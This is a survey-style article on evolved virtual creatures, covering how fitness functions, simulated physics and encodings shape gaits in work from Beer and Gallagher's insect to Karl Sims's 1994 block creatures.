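# Evolved Virtual Creatures and Locomotion from Simple Fitness Functions

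## Evolutionary search, fitness functions and simulated bodies

Evolved virtual creatures are simulated bodies whose controllers, and often shapes, come from repeated random variation and selection instead of from an animator or engineer. Researchers began to build them in the early 1990s. In most experiments, they specified the desired behaviour only through a numerical score, such as the distance a creature covered in ten seconds, and creatures with higher scores left more descendants. Populations that started from random designs produced swimmers, walkers and hoppers, as well as creatures that scored well by toppling over or triggering a fault in the simulator.

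The main question about these results is how much of a creature's movement comes from the score it receives, and how much from its body, its world and the search method. If a simulated animal selected only for distance evolves a trot, its legs, its joints and the friction of the ground may have shaped that gait along with the score. Another search method using the same score might have produced a different way of moving.

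### The evolutionary loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. A computer program can meet all three. It copies a data structure in memory, changes parts of the copy at random, and applies a rule to select which copies to keep. This rule is usually a fitness function, which gives a creature a numerical score based on one trial.

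The genotype is the data structure that encodes a creature. The program uses it to build the phenotype, the body together with its controller. The body's shape, parts and joints make up its morphology. The controller is the function that turns sensor readings and internal state into joint commands. Mutation changes the genotype, while selection depends on how the phenotype performs, so a small mutation can produce a very different creature or no visible difference.

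In a hypothetical iteration of the loop, each genotype holds two numbers: the length of a pair of legs and the rate at which they swing. The program builds a walker from each genotype, runs it for ten seconds and records the distance it travels.

| Walker | Leg length (cm) | Swings per second | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 35 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 25 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
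| E | 50 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The program keeps the best two, B and D, and deletes the other three. It replaces them with two copies of B's genotype and one of D's, each with a small random change. One child of B has legs of 38 cm and covers 3.4 m. The other swings its legs 1.9 times a second and covers only 1.8 m. D's child, with a slower swing of 1.7 times a second, covers 2.6 m.

The average distance has risen from 1.56 m to 2.64 m in one generation. Deleting A, C and E accounts for all of that rise, since B and D already averaged 2.7 m. Mutation contributed one walker that beats B. In the next round, B and its long-legged child survive and D's family dies out, even though D's child improved on its parent. Populations tend to fill with close relatives in this way.

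Selection can be gentler. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that first appeared in 1999, describe a common rule under which a parent's chance of selection is its share of the total fitness:

$$\Pr(p_i) = \frac{\text{Fitness}(p_i)}{\sum_j \text{Fitness}(p_j)}$$

Under this rule B would win about 38% of the draws and even E would win 4%. Weak genotypes last longer, which helps when mediocre designs are steps toward a good one. Many programs also recombine parents, so a child might take its leg length from B and its swing rate from D. Real populations are larger than five, usually on the order of 100 to 1,000 according to Moriarty and colleagues.

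Evolutionary search needs little from the experimenter. A survey by Moriarty and colleagues lists two requirements: a suitable mapping between genotypes and candidate solutions, and a suitable fitness function. The search does not depend on knowing why one creature travelled further than another, so it can alter the length of a bone as easily as the strength of a connection in a neural network. The mapping is hard to get right. According to the survey, many studies have found that success depends heavily on how the genotype represents a solution.

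### What a physics simulator computes

Between the genotype and the distance stands a physics simulator, a program that moves a body forward through time in steps of a small fraction of a second. The tutorial *Contact Dynamics* gives the equation that such a program solves at each step:

$$M(q)\,\dot{v} = \tau - h(q, v) + J^\top(q)\, f$$

Here $q$ is the position of the body and all its joints, $v$ is their velocity and $\dot{v}$ is their acceleration. $M$ is the inertia of the body in its present posture. The controller supplies $\tau$, the torques at the joints. The term $h$ includes the centrifugal and Coriolis effects of moving limbs and, by the usual convention, gravity. The last term converts the contact forces $f$, such as the push of the ground on a foot, into equivalent forces at the joints. The simulator solves for the acceleration, uses it to update the velocity and then the position,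 and repeats. With steps of five milliseconds, a ten-second trial takes 2,000 steps.

Contact is the difficult part to simulate. The simulator must find forces that keep the foot from sinking into the floor and stay within the friction cone, meaning that the sideways force cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together. If that multiple is 0.5 and a foot presses down with 100 newtons, the ground can push it forward with at most 50 newtons, and the foot slips if the leg drives harder. Joint forces are internal to the body and cannot move its centre of mass on their own, so on flat land, without wind or drag, a walker depends on friction to move forward.

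Programmers have some freedom in how they model contact and friction. According to the documentation of MuJoCo, a simulator that researchers have used for locomotion benchmarks since the mid-2010s, simulators usually define frictional contact forces as the solution to a mathematical problem that takes a great deal of computation to solve exactly. MuJoCo replaces it with an easier optimization problem that allows soft contacts. Such engineering choices also affect which movements earn high fitness.

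The laws of the simulated world thus act as an unstated part of the goal. A fitness function based on distance specifies how to score a movement, but the simulated physics determines which movements score well. With the same fitness function, a shuffling gait that relies on grip loses its advantage on a slippery floor, and paddling becomes advantageous when a resisting fluid replaces ground and gravity.

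Errors in the simulator are also part of that unstated goal. Lehman and colleagues describe how the developers of *NERO*, a video game in which robotic characters evolve during play, encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. The robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. Once the developers fixed the bug, the robots went round the walls. Researchers call a solution an exploit when it scores highly in a way the experimenter did not intend, whether through the fitness function or a fault in the simulator. Selection based only on the score cannot distinguish an exploit from a sound solution.

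Several researchers have reproduced the results of Karl Sims's 1994 block creatures on ordinary PCs, so the broad findings do not depend on the quirks of one program. Taylor and Massey, who were among those researchers, describe this work in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They also show how off-the-shelf physics engines can be used for it, though they note some deficiencies.

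### Fitness and reward

Reinforcement learning, the other main way to obtain a controller by trial and error, aims for a controller, called a policy, that earns a high total reward. The simulator can give the policy a reward at every time step. An experimenter can use the total as fitness. For example, if the reward at each step is forward speed multiplied by the length of the step, the total for a trial is the distance covered. *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the fitness of each neural network to its average total reward over several trials.

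Evolutionary search uses less of the information in a trial than reinforcement learning does. Suppose walker B covered its 3.0 m in the first eight seconds and then fell. Its fitness is 3.0, the same as for a walker that moved at 0.3 m per second and stayed upright. A reinforcement learner that receives a reward at each step has the whole record of speeds and can connect the fall with the posture just before it.

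Moriarty and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid, moves right or down, and collects the points written in each square until it leaves the grid. The highest possible total is 17. Their sample population has five policies, each listing one move for each of the 25 squares, with fitness values of 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16. The policies that scored 17 and 16 differ in six entries, but only the move at the centre square caused the difference in score, because neither agent visited the other five squares. Following the two paths reveals this, but the fitness values alone do not. A policy that reproduces passes on all its entries, including those it never used.

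Evolution separates good moves from bad ones only statistically, over many policies and generations. In the same grid, moving down from one square near the start leads to a loss of five points. Policies that make this move tend to score badly and leave fewer offspring, and all five policies in the sample move right from that square instead. Moriarty and colleagues call this process implicit credit assignment.

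The reinforcement learning method that they set against it, temporal-difference learning, assigns credit explicitly. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total reward still to come from each state $s$, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the estimate for one posture is 5, the estimate for the next posture is 2 and no reward arrives in between, then 5 was probably too high, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it drops to 4.7. Over many trials a reward at the very end works its way back through the states that led to it.

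Reinforcement learning does not need a reward at every step. *AGAR* (2026), a paper on evolving computer programs with language models, points out that it often runs on a single reward at the end of a trial. This makes learning statistically harder, but credit can still be passed back through the trial because each state leads to the next. A child in an evolutionary search is a new object and does not follow from its parent in that sense, so there is no sequence of states along which to pass credit back.

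Scoring only whole trials takes a lot of data. *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, calls the evolutionary use of experience very wasteful, because the search gets no feedback on a bad move until the trial ends, and that feedback shows only that the policy as a whole did poorly. Even a grid of 25 squares with two possible moves in each allows $2^{25}$ policies, about 33.6 million, while a learner that values each move in each square has 50 numbers to estimate.

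Evolutionary search can also benefit from ignoring the details of a trial. Moriarty and colleagues built a task in which two situations gave the agent the same sensor reading, "blue", although the same action earned a very high reward in one and a poor one in the other. A temporal-difference learner kept one entry for "blue", averaged the two outcomes and settled in every run on a policy with an expected reward of 1.0. The best policy for an agent with those sensors avoids the bad blue state and has an expected reward of 1.875. An evolutionary search with 50 policies consistently brought 80% of its population to that optimum. A simulated walker with a few joint-angle sensors may well face the same difficulty, since one set of angles can occur both in a steady stride and in the middle of a fall. But the learner in this test was very simple, and Moriarty and colleagues note that adding earlier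 observations to the sensor readings had helped such learners in initial studies.

Learning can be better than evolution at preserving responses to rare events. If a walker seldom stumbles, mutations can accumulate in the part of its genotype that controls recovery without lowering its fitness, and a reflex that evolved earlier may disappear. A learner that stores its values in a table keeps what it recorded about stumbling, although one that uses a neural network can lose that information too.

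Some later work uses computing power to narrow the gap. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines a method that perturbs a controller's parameters at random and moves them towards the perturbations that scored best. The method works regardless of how long rewards are delayed and needs no value estimates. It uses data less efficiently, but its trials can run on many processors at once.

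### What counts as emergent

A gait is a repeating pattern of limb movement that carries a body along. Writers on these experiments often call the gaits emergent. Lehman and colleagues associate the word with phenomena that arise from lower-level parts but are best understood at a more abstract level of description. A trot fits this description because a reader would not see it in 2,000 lines of joint forces, even though they contain it. For evolved creatures, it is enough to call a gait emergent if nobody specified it, even if somebody specified the joints, the sensors and the score. This narrower sense is also easier to check.

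By that standard, almost nothing about the five invented walkers is emergent. Their genotype already specified swinging legs and left only their length and rate to the search. A controller that starts as a network with random connection strengths leaves more to the search, including the order in which the legs move and perhaps the rhythm. A designer who supplies a ready-made oscillator or a symmetrical body decides part of the result in advance.

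Surprise is a less reliable guide than a list of what the experimenter fixed in advance, because the list does not change after the fact. Lehman and colleagues treat surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience and warn that hindsight makes an unexpected result look obvious.

An experimenter has to vary the score, the body, the world or the search method while holding the others fixed to find out what each contributes. Few studies did this deliberately, and most of the evidence comes from comparing ten lines of work: neural oscillators evolved for walking and swimming; Sims's block creatures; creatures that fell instead of walking; artificial worlds without a stated goal; genetic encodings that grow bodies and gaits; controllers optimized for computer animation before deep learning; soft creatures built from voxels, which are small cubes of material; a six-legged robot that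 recovers from damage; evolution strategies on the MuJoCo benchmarks; and random search on the same benchmarks. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained obstacle-course runners by reinforcement learning in 2017, which allows a comparison with a method from outside this tradition.

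## Walking and swimming from evolved neural oscillators

Randall Beer and John Gallagher described one of the earliest of these creatures, a simulated six-legged insect, in their 1992 paper *Evolving Dynamical Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior*. A small network of artificial neurons drove each leg, and a controller's fitness was the distance the insect walked forward in a fixed time. Neither the score nor the starting networks specified a rhythm or an order for the legs. The insects with the best networks walked with a tripod gait, as real insects do when moving fast. In this gait, the front and rear legs on one side step together with the middle leg on the other side, then the other three legs step.

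### The insect's leg circuit

Beer and Gallagher used continuous-time recurrent neural networks. In a recurrent network the connections form loops, so its activity depends on its own recent past as well as on the present sensor readings. Gallagher and Beer, in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*, later put the same kind of network into a one-legged walker. Each neuron $i$ follows the equation

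$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i$$

The state $y_i$ corresponds roughly to the voltage of a nerve cell. Neuron $j$'s output is $\sigma(y_j + \theta_j)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and the bias $\theta_j$ sets how easily the neuron turns on. The weight $w_{ji}$ multiplies the output from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$; a positive weight excites the receiving neuron and a negative one inhibits it. $I_i$ is the weighted input from the sensors. The term $-y_i$ is a leak that draws the state back to zero when no input arrives, and the time constant $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the state changes. If $\tau_i$ is 0.5 seconds and a neuron at rest receives a steady input of 3, its state climbs to about 1.9 in the first half second and then levels off towards 3.

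Beer and Gallagher gave each leg five neurons. One motor neuron raised and lowered the foot, two others swung the leg forwards and backwards, and the other two had no assigned function. All five received the leg's angle from a sensor. The six legs shared one set of parameter values. Connections between legs joined matching neurons in opposite legs and in neighbouring legs on the same side. This kept the genotype to 50 numbers, whereas a fully connected network of 30 neurons would need 900 numbers for its weights alone.

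A planted leg pushed the body along, and a raised leg swung freely. In the simulator, the insect could advance only while its planted feet supported its centre of mass. This takes at least three feet, so the insect could never walk with more than three legs in the air. A tripod gait raises three legs at a time, the most this rule allows, so the rule largely explains why the distance score favoured that gait.

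### Walking with and without leg sensors

*Hexapod Gait Control by a Neural Network* treats it as an open question whether a gait comes from sensory input at the legs or from central control. Beer and Gallagher explored this question by evolving controllers under three conditions. When the leg sensors worked in every trial, the controllers came to depend on them, and the insects stopped walking if the sensors were removed. When the insects never had sensors, the networks evolved to produce the stepping rhythm internally. When the sensors worked in only some trials, the controllers used them to improve walking when they were available, but the insects could also walk without them.

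A central pattern generator is a neural circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Beer and Gallagher's insects needed one only if they had to walk without sensory feedback at least some of the time. All three conditions scored the insects by distance, so the difference came from the sensors available during evolution. Selection did not favor an internal rhythm in insects that always received one from their legs.

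A leg can supply the rhythm for a controller with only one neuron. Without sensor input, a neuron with a self-connection of weight 8 and a bias of −4 has two stable states, one at about 0.17, where its output is almost off, and one at about 7.83, where it is almost fully on. In this example, the leg swings forward while the neuron is on and backward while it is off, and the angle sensor's input rises as the leg moves back. When that input passes about 1.07, the "off" state disappears and the neuron switches on. The leg then swings forward until the input drops below −1.07, the neuron switches off, and the cycle repeats. Without the sensor, the neuron stays in one state and the leg stops at one end of its range. To oscillate without a sensor, the circuit needs at least one more neuron in place of the leg, such as a slow one that the first neuron excites and that inhibits it in return.

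Gallagher and Beer found a similar mechanism in their one-legged walker, which had to move under falling objects and catch them. They removed neurons selectively and traced the leg's swing to two motor neurons and the angle sensors. Feedback from the sensors switched this circuit between two resting states. In four of five evolutionary runs, the best walker waited for an object with its foot raised and its leg swinging, then put the foot down at the right moments to step. The best walker from the fifth run paced back and forth while it waited.

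### How coupled rhythms settle into a gait

Walking also requires the rhythms of different legs to keep the right timing. A phase oscillator leaves out everything about a rhythm except how far it has progressed through its cycle, which makes the timing easy to analyse:

$$\frac{d\phi_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sin(\phi_j - \phi_i - \phi_{ij})$$

The phase $\phi_i$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$ over one cycle, and $\omega_i$ is the speed at which the oscillator would run alone. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how strongly oscillator $j$ influences oscillator $i$ (the reverse of the index order above), and $\phi_{ij}$ is the phase difference that the coupling favours. The sine term speeds oscillator $i$ up if it has fallen behind that difference and slows it down if it has run ahead.

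Take two legs with the same natural speed, coupled both ways with strength $w$ and a favoured difference of half a cycle, $\phi_{12} = \phi_{21} = \pi$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a rule for the difference $\psi = \phi_2 - \phi_1$:

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = 2w \sin\psi$$

The difference stops changing at $\psi = 0$, where the legs move together, and at $\psi = \pi$, where they alternate. Moving together is unstable because the right-hand side is positive for any small positive $\psi$, so the difference grows. At $\psi = \pi$ the coupling corrects small deviations, so the legs keep alternating. With $w = 1$ per second, a starting difference of 10 degrees grows to 66 degrees after one second, 156 after two and 177 after three.

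If the second leg would naturally run faster by $\Delta$ radians per second, the rule becomes $d\psi/dt = \Delta + 2w\sin\psi$. With $\Delta = 1$ and $w = 1$, the legs still lock, but the faster one leads by 210 degrees instead of 180. If $\Delta$ is larger than $2w$, they never lock.

The same rule helps explain the insect's tripod gait. If every leg alternates with the leg opposite and with its neighbours on the same side, the six legs fall into two groups, each made up of the front and rear legs of one side and the middle leg of the other. Beer and Gallagher connected only opposite and neighbouring legs. The search still had to find weights that made these pairs alternate, but the wiring then largely determined the gait.

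### Lampreys and salamanders

The lamprey, an eel-like fish without paired fins, swims by sending waves along its body from head to tail. Small pieces of its spinal cord can oscillate when isolated from the rest, so biologists regard the cord as a chain of coupled oscillators, one per segment. Each segment oscillates slightly later than the one in front of it. Örjan Ekeberg had built a model of this circuit by hand. In *From lampreys to salamanders* (1998), Ijspeert, Hallam and Willshaw used evolution to find out whether a differently wired circuit could control swimming as well.

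They evolved the controller in three stages. The first stage evolved a single segment, which scored well if its left and right motor neurons oscillated regularly in alternation, if the frequency rose with the level of excitation, and if it used few connections. This fitness function specified a rhythm explicitly, unlike the insect's. The second stage evolved the coupling between copies of one good segment. It rewarded waves that travelled down the body and control of swimming speed through either the frequency or the length of the waves. The last stage evolved connections from cells that sense the stretching of the body, so that the lamprey could cross a barrier of water flowing against it. A lamprey without those connections bent sharply at the edge of the barrier and ended up swimming at right angles to its original course.

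Ijspeert and colleagues based the neuron model, the maximum number of neurons, the division into segments and the left-right symmetry of the body on biology. The search determined the wiring inside a segment and which interneurons excite and which inhibit. Every run produced regular oscillations at variable frequency. One run produced a circuit much like the lamprey's, but others produced quite different ones, and most needed only four interneurons.

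In the later *Evolving Swimming Controllers for a Simulated Lamprey with Inspiration from Neurobiology*, Ijspeert, Hallam and Willshaw (2004) report that the best evolved controllers covered larger ranges of frequency, phase lag and speed than Ekeberg's model. According to the 1998 paper, however, the evolved circuits generally had less independent control over frequency and wavelength. They could also turn if one side of the cord received more excitation, although the fitness function had not rewarded turning. The natural circuit is therefore one of several that produce good swimming in this body, and neither the water nor the fitness function alone determines the wiring.

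Biologists disagree about what causes the lag between segments in real lampreys. In the phase equation, it could come from differences in natural speed, $\omega_i$, or from the phase differences that the couplings favour, $\phi_{ij}$. When Ijspeert and colleagues fixed the segment wiring to match the animal and evolved only the couplings, the resulting circuits used both. This is evidence that the combination works, but it does not show that lampreys use it.

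For the salamander, Ijspeert and colleagues added four limbs to the simulated body and copied two of the segmental oscillators to drive them. A salamander in water undulates like a lamprey. On land, its trunk bends in an S-shaped standing wave with still points at the shoulders and hips, and each bend extends the reach of a limb. The controller had separate swimming and walking circuits, and excitation from the brain stem selected between them. The researchers state that they had no biological evidence for assuming that the walking circuit connects directly to the trunk muscles.

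The fitness function for walking multiplied top speed, the range of speeds available, and a measure of the use of all four limbs. Ijspeert and colleagues added the last term because early tests often produced gaits that left some limbs idle, since extra limbs slow the animal down unless they are well coordinated. One run still produced a walker that used only its hind limbs. Of the nine controllers that used all four, five moved the fore and hind limbs in strict alternation, as salamanders do. These five bent the trunk to lengthen the stride, although no term of the fitness function directly rewarded bending. Two others came close to alternation, and the remaining two lifted both limbs on the same side at once.

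Those two gaits might not have worked in a more realistic simulation. The salamander moved in two dimensions, so it could not fall over, and its planted feet could not slip. Ijspeert and colleagues note that an animal lifting both limbs on one side might roll over in three dimensions. When they excited the swimming circuit instead, the same body swam with its limbs held against the trunk. It swam more slowly than the lamprey because the limbs added mass and drag.

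### A biped in three dimensions

In *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, Reil and Husbands (2002) worked with a body that falls over easily. Their biped was a pair of legs joined at the hips, with knees but no feet or ankles, in a three-dimensional physics engine. A network of ten fully interconnected neurons controlled it, using the same type of neuron as Beer and Gallagher's insect. Six of the ten were motor neurons. The network received no information about the body's position or balance.

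Each motor neuron set a desired angle for its joint, and a simulated spring with damping pulled the joint towards that angle:

$$T = k_s(\theta_d - \theta) - k_d\,\dot\theta$$

where $T$ is the torque, $\theta_d$ and $\theta$ are the desired and actual angles, and $k_s$ and $k_d$ set the stiffness and the damping. If a knee starts to buckle under the weight of the body, the spring resists at once, without any change in the network's output. Some of what looks like control in this walker is therefore a property of the joints, which Reil and Husbands had tuned by hand.

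Fitness was the distance from the starting point when the trial ended. A trial lasted at most 50 seconds and stopped early if the centre of gravity dropped below a set height. Measuring distance from the start instead of along the path favoured straight lines over circles, and the height rule penalised falls and crouching gaits. Reil and Husbands ran the search 100 times from random populations of 50 networks, for 120 generations each. In each generation they replaced the worse half of the population with copies of the better half and mutated one value per network on average.

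Ten of the 100 runs produced stable walkers. These walked an average of 20.6 metres in 50 seconds, while the best individuals from the other runs averaged 7.9 metres before falling. In further trials, the stable walkers could walk indefinitely. Their gaits varied widely, with knees that swung freely in some and stayed straight in others. Some walkers limped, and a few walked backwards. Several gaits resembled human walking, though nobody had selected for that.

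The walkers' stability depended on flat, undisturbed ground. Reil and Husbands gave one of the stable walkers two "ears" and evolved the connections from them so that it would approach a sound. It turned towards the source, but its gait became unstable close to it, where the signal fluctuated strongly. They concluded that the biped would need to sense its balance and its own limbs to cope with uneven terrain or changes of direction. This matches the result from the insect, since a network without sensory input cannot react to a stumble.

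### How much a built-in rhythm gives away

Walking is a repeated movement, and most controllers in this tradition have some built-in tendency to repeat, so critics can fairly object that the designer supplied much of the solution. Reil and Husbands chose a densely recurrent network because such networks tend to settle into cycles. *Evolution of central pattern generators* (2008) goes further and gives a two-dimensional biped ready-made half-centre oscillators, which are pairs of neurons that inhibit each other and so fire in turn. In *Evolving Dynamic Gaits on a Physical Robot* (2004), Zykov, Bongard and Lipson evolved gaits directly on a pneumatic robot, using an encoding that guaranteed a rhythm but left its speed and pattern open. Karl Sims's block creatures of 1994 had neurons that oscillated on their own, and the genotype of the six-legged robot that recovers from damage describes periodic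 leg movements directly.

Most of Reil and Husbands' failed networks did not oscillate at all. Their walkers covered a short distance while the network's activity settled down from its starting values, and then fell. When Reil and Husbands added a reward for cyclic activity, the share of successful runs rose from 10% with the original score to 80%, so finding a rhythm was the main obstacle for the search. The extra reward did not save computing time in proportion, because failed walkers fall early and their trials are short.

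Two decades later, Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion*, directly compared two controllers for a four-legged robot. One was based on a model of the mammalian spinal cord, and the other was a plain feed-forward network with no built-in rhythm. They tuned the spinal model's rhythm circuit by hand and froze it, so training adjusted only the layers that convert the rhythm into joint movements and feed signals from the leg sensors back into the circuit. Both controllers were trained in simulation by evolution strategies, with a reward for moving forward at a target speed.

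The two controllers reached similar final scores. The plain network did slightly better on flat ground, while the rhythmic one needed less data to learn on bumpy ground and used 92 parameters instead of 79,372. Shrinking the plain network made it worse, so the rhythmic controller's small size was not why it needed less data.

For this body and scoring method, the fixed rhythm had a large effect on how the robot moved but little effect on its score. In three training runs on flat ground, the plain network produced one good walk, one limp and one shuffle along the floor, while the rhythmic controller produced consistent stepping in all three. The physical robot fell immediately in every attempt with the plain network. With the rhythmic controller, it walked in most trials, although less smoothly than in simulation.

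Bhattasali and colleagues also froze the command that selects the gait. When they left it free, training usually settled on a bound, the fastest gait, even when the target speed was slow. The walking gait in their main results was therefore the designers' choice, and the reward alone would probably have produced a different gait.

The objection holds for the timing of the legs, but a rhythm alone is not enough for walking. On the physical robot, the untrained rhythmic controller stayed upright and moved its feet only slightly. Its connections from the rhythm to the joints were already roughly correct, but training had to refine them before the robot could cover ground. A fifth of Reil and Husbands's runs also failed, even with a reward for cyclic activity. The comparison with the plain network does not isolate the effect of the rhythm, because the spinal design also included left-right symmetry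 and some ready-made reflexes.

Recent designs often build in the oscillator and use learning for other parts of the controller. *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (2025) describes a controller meant to keep learning new ways of moving while the robot is in use. One layer generates a rhythm with a ring of neurons. Each neuron excites the next, which inhibits it in return, so activity travels round the ring. The designers fixed each neuron's connection to itself at 20 and its bias at −13. If outputs run from 0 to 1, a fully active neuron gives itself a net input of 7 and stays on until the next neuron shuts it off, while a silent neuron stays off until a neighbour excites it. Some neurons always pass the activity on, which keeps the rhythm going. Others do so only when they receive a selection signal, which lets the robot switch between behaviours.

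## Karl Sims's block creatures of 1994

Researchers designed the bodies of the insect, the lamprey, the salamander and the biped by hand and evolved only the controllers. Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved the bodies as well. He presented his creatures, which were made of jointed rectangular blocks, at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH in 1994 and in a four-minute video. In his summary of the video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims says the creatures came from many independent simulations, with populations of several hundred. He selected them for swimming, walking, jumping, following a light or competing for a cube.

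Earlier researchers had optimized controllers for two-dimensional stick figures they designed themselves. Sims evolved the number of blocks, their shapes and joints, and the wiring of the controller. He still decided which kinds of joint, sensor and neuron were available and how to score a trial.

### From a graph to a body

The genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way connections between them. Each node describes one kind of block by its dimensions, the joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn. There are seven joint types, from a rigid joint to a ball joint. Each connection attaches a child block to a parent and sets the child's position on the parent's surface, its orientation and its size.

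To build a body, the program starts at a root node, makes a block, and follows every connection that leads out of the node. If a connection leads back to the same node, the program makes another block of that kind, up to a number called the recursive limit. A connection can also include a reflection, which produces a mirror image of the limb. Some connections have a "terminal-only" flag, so they apply only to the last block in a repeating chain, where they can add a tail or a hand.

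A small hypothetical genotype shows how much repetition this allows:

| Node | Recursive limit | Connections leading out |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 3 | Trunk, at 0.8 times the size; Leg; Leg, mirrored; Tail, terminal-only |
| Leg | 2 | Leg |
| Tail | 1 | None |

The program makes a first trunk block, say 10 cm long. The Trunk node's connection to itself adds a second block of 8 cm and a third of 6.4 cm, and the tail goes on the third. Each trunk block gets a leg on either side, and each leg gets a second segment because the Leg node also connects to itself. The three nodes produce a body of sixteen parts, with three trunk blocks, twelve leg blocks and a tail.

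One mutation can therefore change many parts. If it lengthens the block in the Leg node, all six legs get longer. If it raises the trunk's limit from 3 to 4, the creature gains five parts: a trunk block and two complete legs of two blocks each. This is an indirect encoding, in which the program reuses instructions to build several parts. A direct encoding, with one entry for each part, would need a separate mutation to lengthen each leg block. However, reuse makes it hard for a mutation to alter only the front left leg.

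### Neurons, sensors and muscles

Each node also contains a smaller graph that describes the block's neurons, its sensors and the effectors that act as its muscles. The program copies this circuit along with the block, so the twelve leg blocks in the example have twelve copies of the same circuit. Each copy has the sensors of its own block, so the legs can move differently. Circuits in adjoining blocks can exchange signals. Another set of neurons, which belongs to no block and appears only once in the body, can coordinate the rest.

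Sims used three types of sensor. Joint sensors measure the angle of a joint. Each face of a block has a contact sensor that reads 1 when the face touches something, including another part of the same creature, and −1 otherwise. Light sensors give the direction of a lamp as three coordinates relative to the block that holds them. Sims enabled the contact sensors on land and the light sensors when he selected creatures for following the lamp.

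Each neuron applies one of 23 functions to at most three weighted inputs. The functions include sums and products, comparisons, an "if", a memory and an integrator. Two are oscillators, which produce a sine or saw-tooth wave even when their inputs are constant. Sims acknowledged that the resulting brain might resemble a dataflow computer program more than a typical neural network. One oscillator connected to one joint is enough to make a limb flap, without the leg feedback or loop of neurons that Beer and Gallagher's insect needed.

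Each effector drives one direction of movement at a joint. Its maximum strength is proportional to the largest cross-section of the two blocks it joins, while a block's mass depends on its volume. If every block in a creature doubles in length, width and height, the effectors become four times as strong but the body becomes eight times as heavy, so the creature has half as much strength for its weight. A gait that works for a small body may therefore fail for a large one of the same shape.

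### The four fitness functions

Sims simulated two environments, land and water. The land had gravity and a flat floor with friction. The water had no gravity, and drag resisted the movement of every exposed surface. Each trial lasted about ten seconds.

| Behaviour | World | Main measure | Correction or alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Water | Speed of the centre of mass | Maximum distance from the start, to favour straight lines; extra weight on speed late in the trial |
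| Walking | Land | Horizontal speed | The body first settles to a stable height, so that falling over earns nothing |
| Jumping | Land | Greatest height of the lowest part | The average height of the lowest part |
| Following | Water or land | Speed towards a light | An average over several positions of the light |

Without the extra weight on late speed, a creature could score well by pushing off once and then drifting. Suppose one swimmer covers 1.7 m in the first five seconds and 0.1 m in the next five, while another paddles steadily and covers 0.75 m in each half. On distance alone, the drifter wins by 1.8 m to 1.5 m. If the first-half distance is multiplied by 0.5 and the second-half distance by 1.5, the drifter scores 1.0 and the paddler still scores 1.5. Sims does not give the weights he used.

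Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on PCs in 1999 and 2000 and found that giving late movement more weight helped somewhat, but their populations still got stuck fairly often on swimmers that pushed once. In an early generation, when most creatures hardly move, a creature can win with a single push, and its descendants can fill the population before a repeated stroke appears. Taylor and Massey thought that longer trials might have favoured repeated strokes in some cases, but longer trials also make a run slower.

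The simulated water's drag affects which strokes earn a high score. Sims made drag proportional to a surface's area and to the speed at which it moves face-on through the water. Suppose a paddle on an almost stationary body sweeps back 0.4 m at 2 m/s and returns at 0.5 m/s, with the same area facing the water. In arbitrary units, the backward stroke produces a force of 2 for 0.2 seconds, and the return stroke produces 0.5 for 0.8 seconds. Multiplying force by time gives 0.4 in each direction, so the strokes cancel. To push the body forward, the paddle has to change its angle or its exposed area on the return stroke.

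Taylor and Massey made drag proportional to the square of the speed. With the same two strokes, force multiplied by time is 0.8 one way and 0.2 the other, so a quick stroke and a slow return move the body without any change of angle. The same fitness function could therefore favour different swimming movements in the two simulations.

To evolve creatures that followed a light, Sims tested each one with the light in different places, so a creature that always swam in one direction would score poorly on average. Reversing the sign of the light sensors' signals could make a creature that followed the light flee from it.

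### One generation

A run starts with 300 random genotypes. The program gives zero fitness to creatures with too many parts and to those whose blocks still overlap after a short simulation meant to push them apart. It tests the others and stops a trial early if the creature is not moving or is doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation.

One fifth of the population, 60 creatures, survives. The survivors produce 240 offspring to fill the other places, in proportion to their fitness. They average four each, so a survivor with twice the group's average fitness would have about eight. The program chooses a method of reproduction at random for each child, with a 40% chance of mutation alone, 30% of crossover and 30% of grafting.

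Mutation can change any number in the genotype, usually by a small amount relative to its current value. It can also add a node, add or remove a connection between blocks, or point a connection at a different node. These changes let a body gain parts that no creature in the first generation had. Larger graphs have more places to mutate, so Sims lowered the mutation rate for each place as the graph grew. Otherwise the children of complex creatures would rarely have resembled their parents.

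In crossover, the program lines up the nodes of two parents in two rows, copies nodes from the first parent up to a random point, and then switches to the second. Each connection keeps its relative target, or gets a random one if that target no longer exists.

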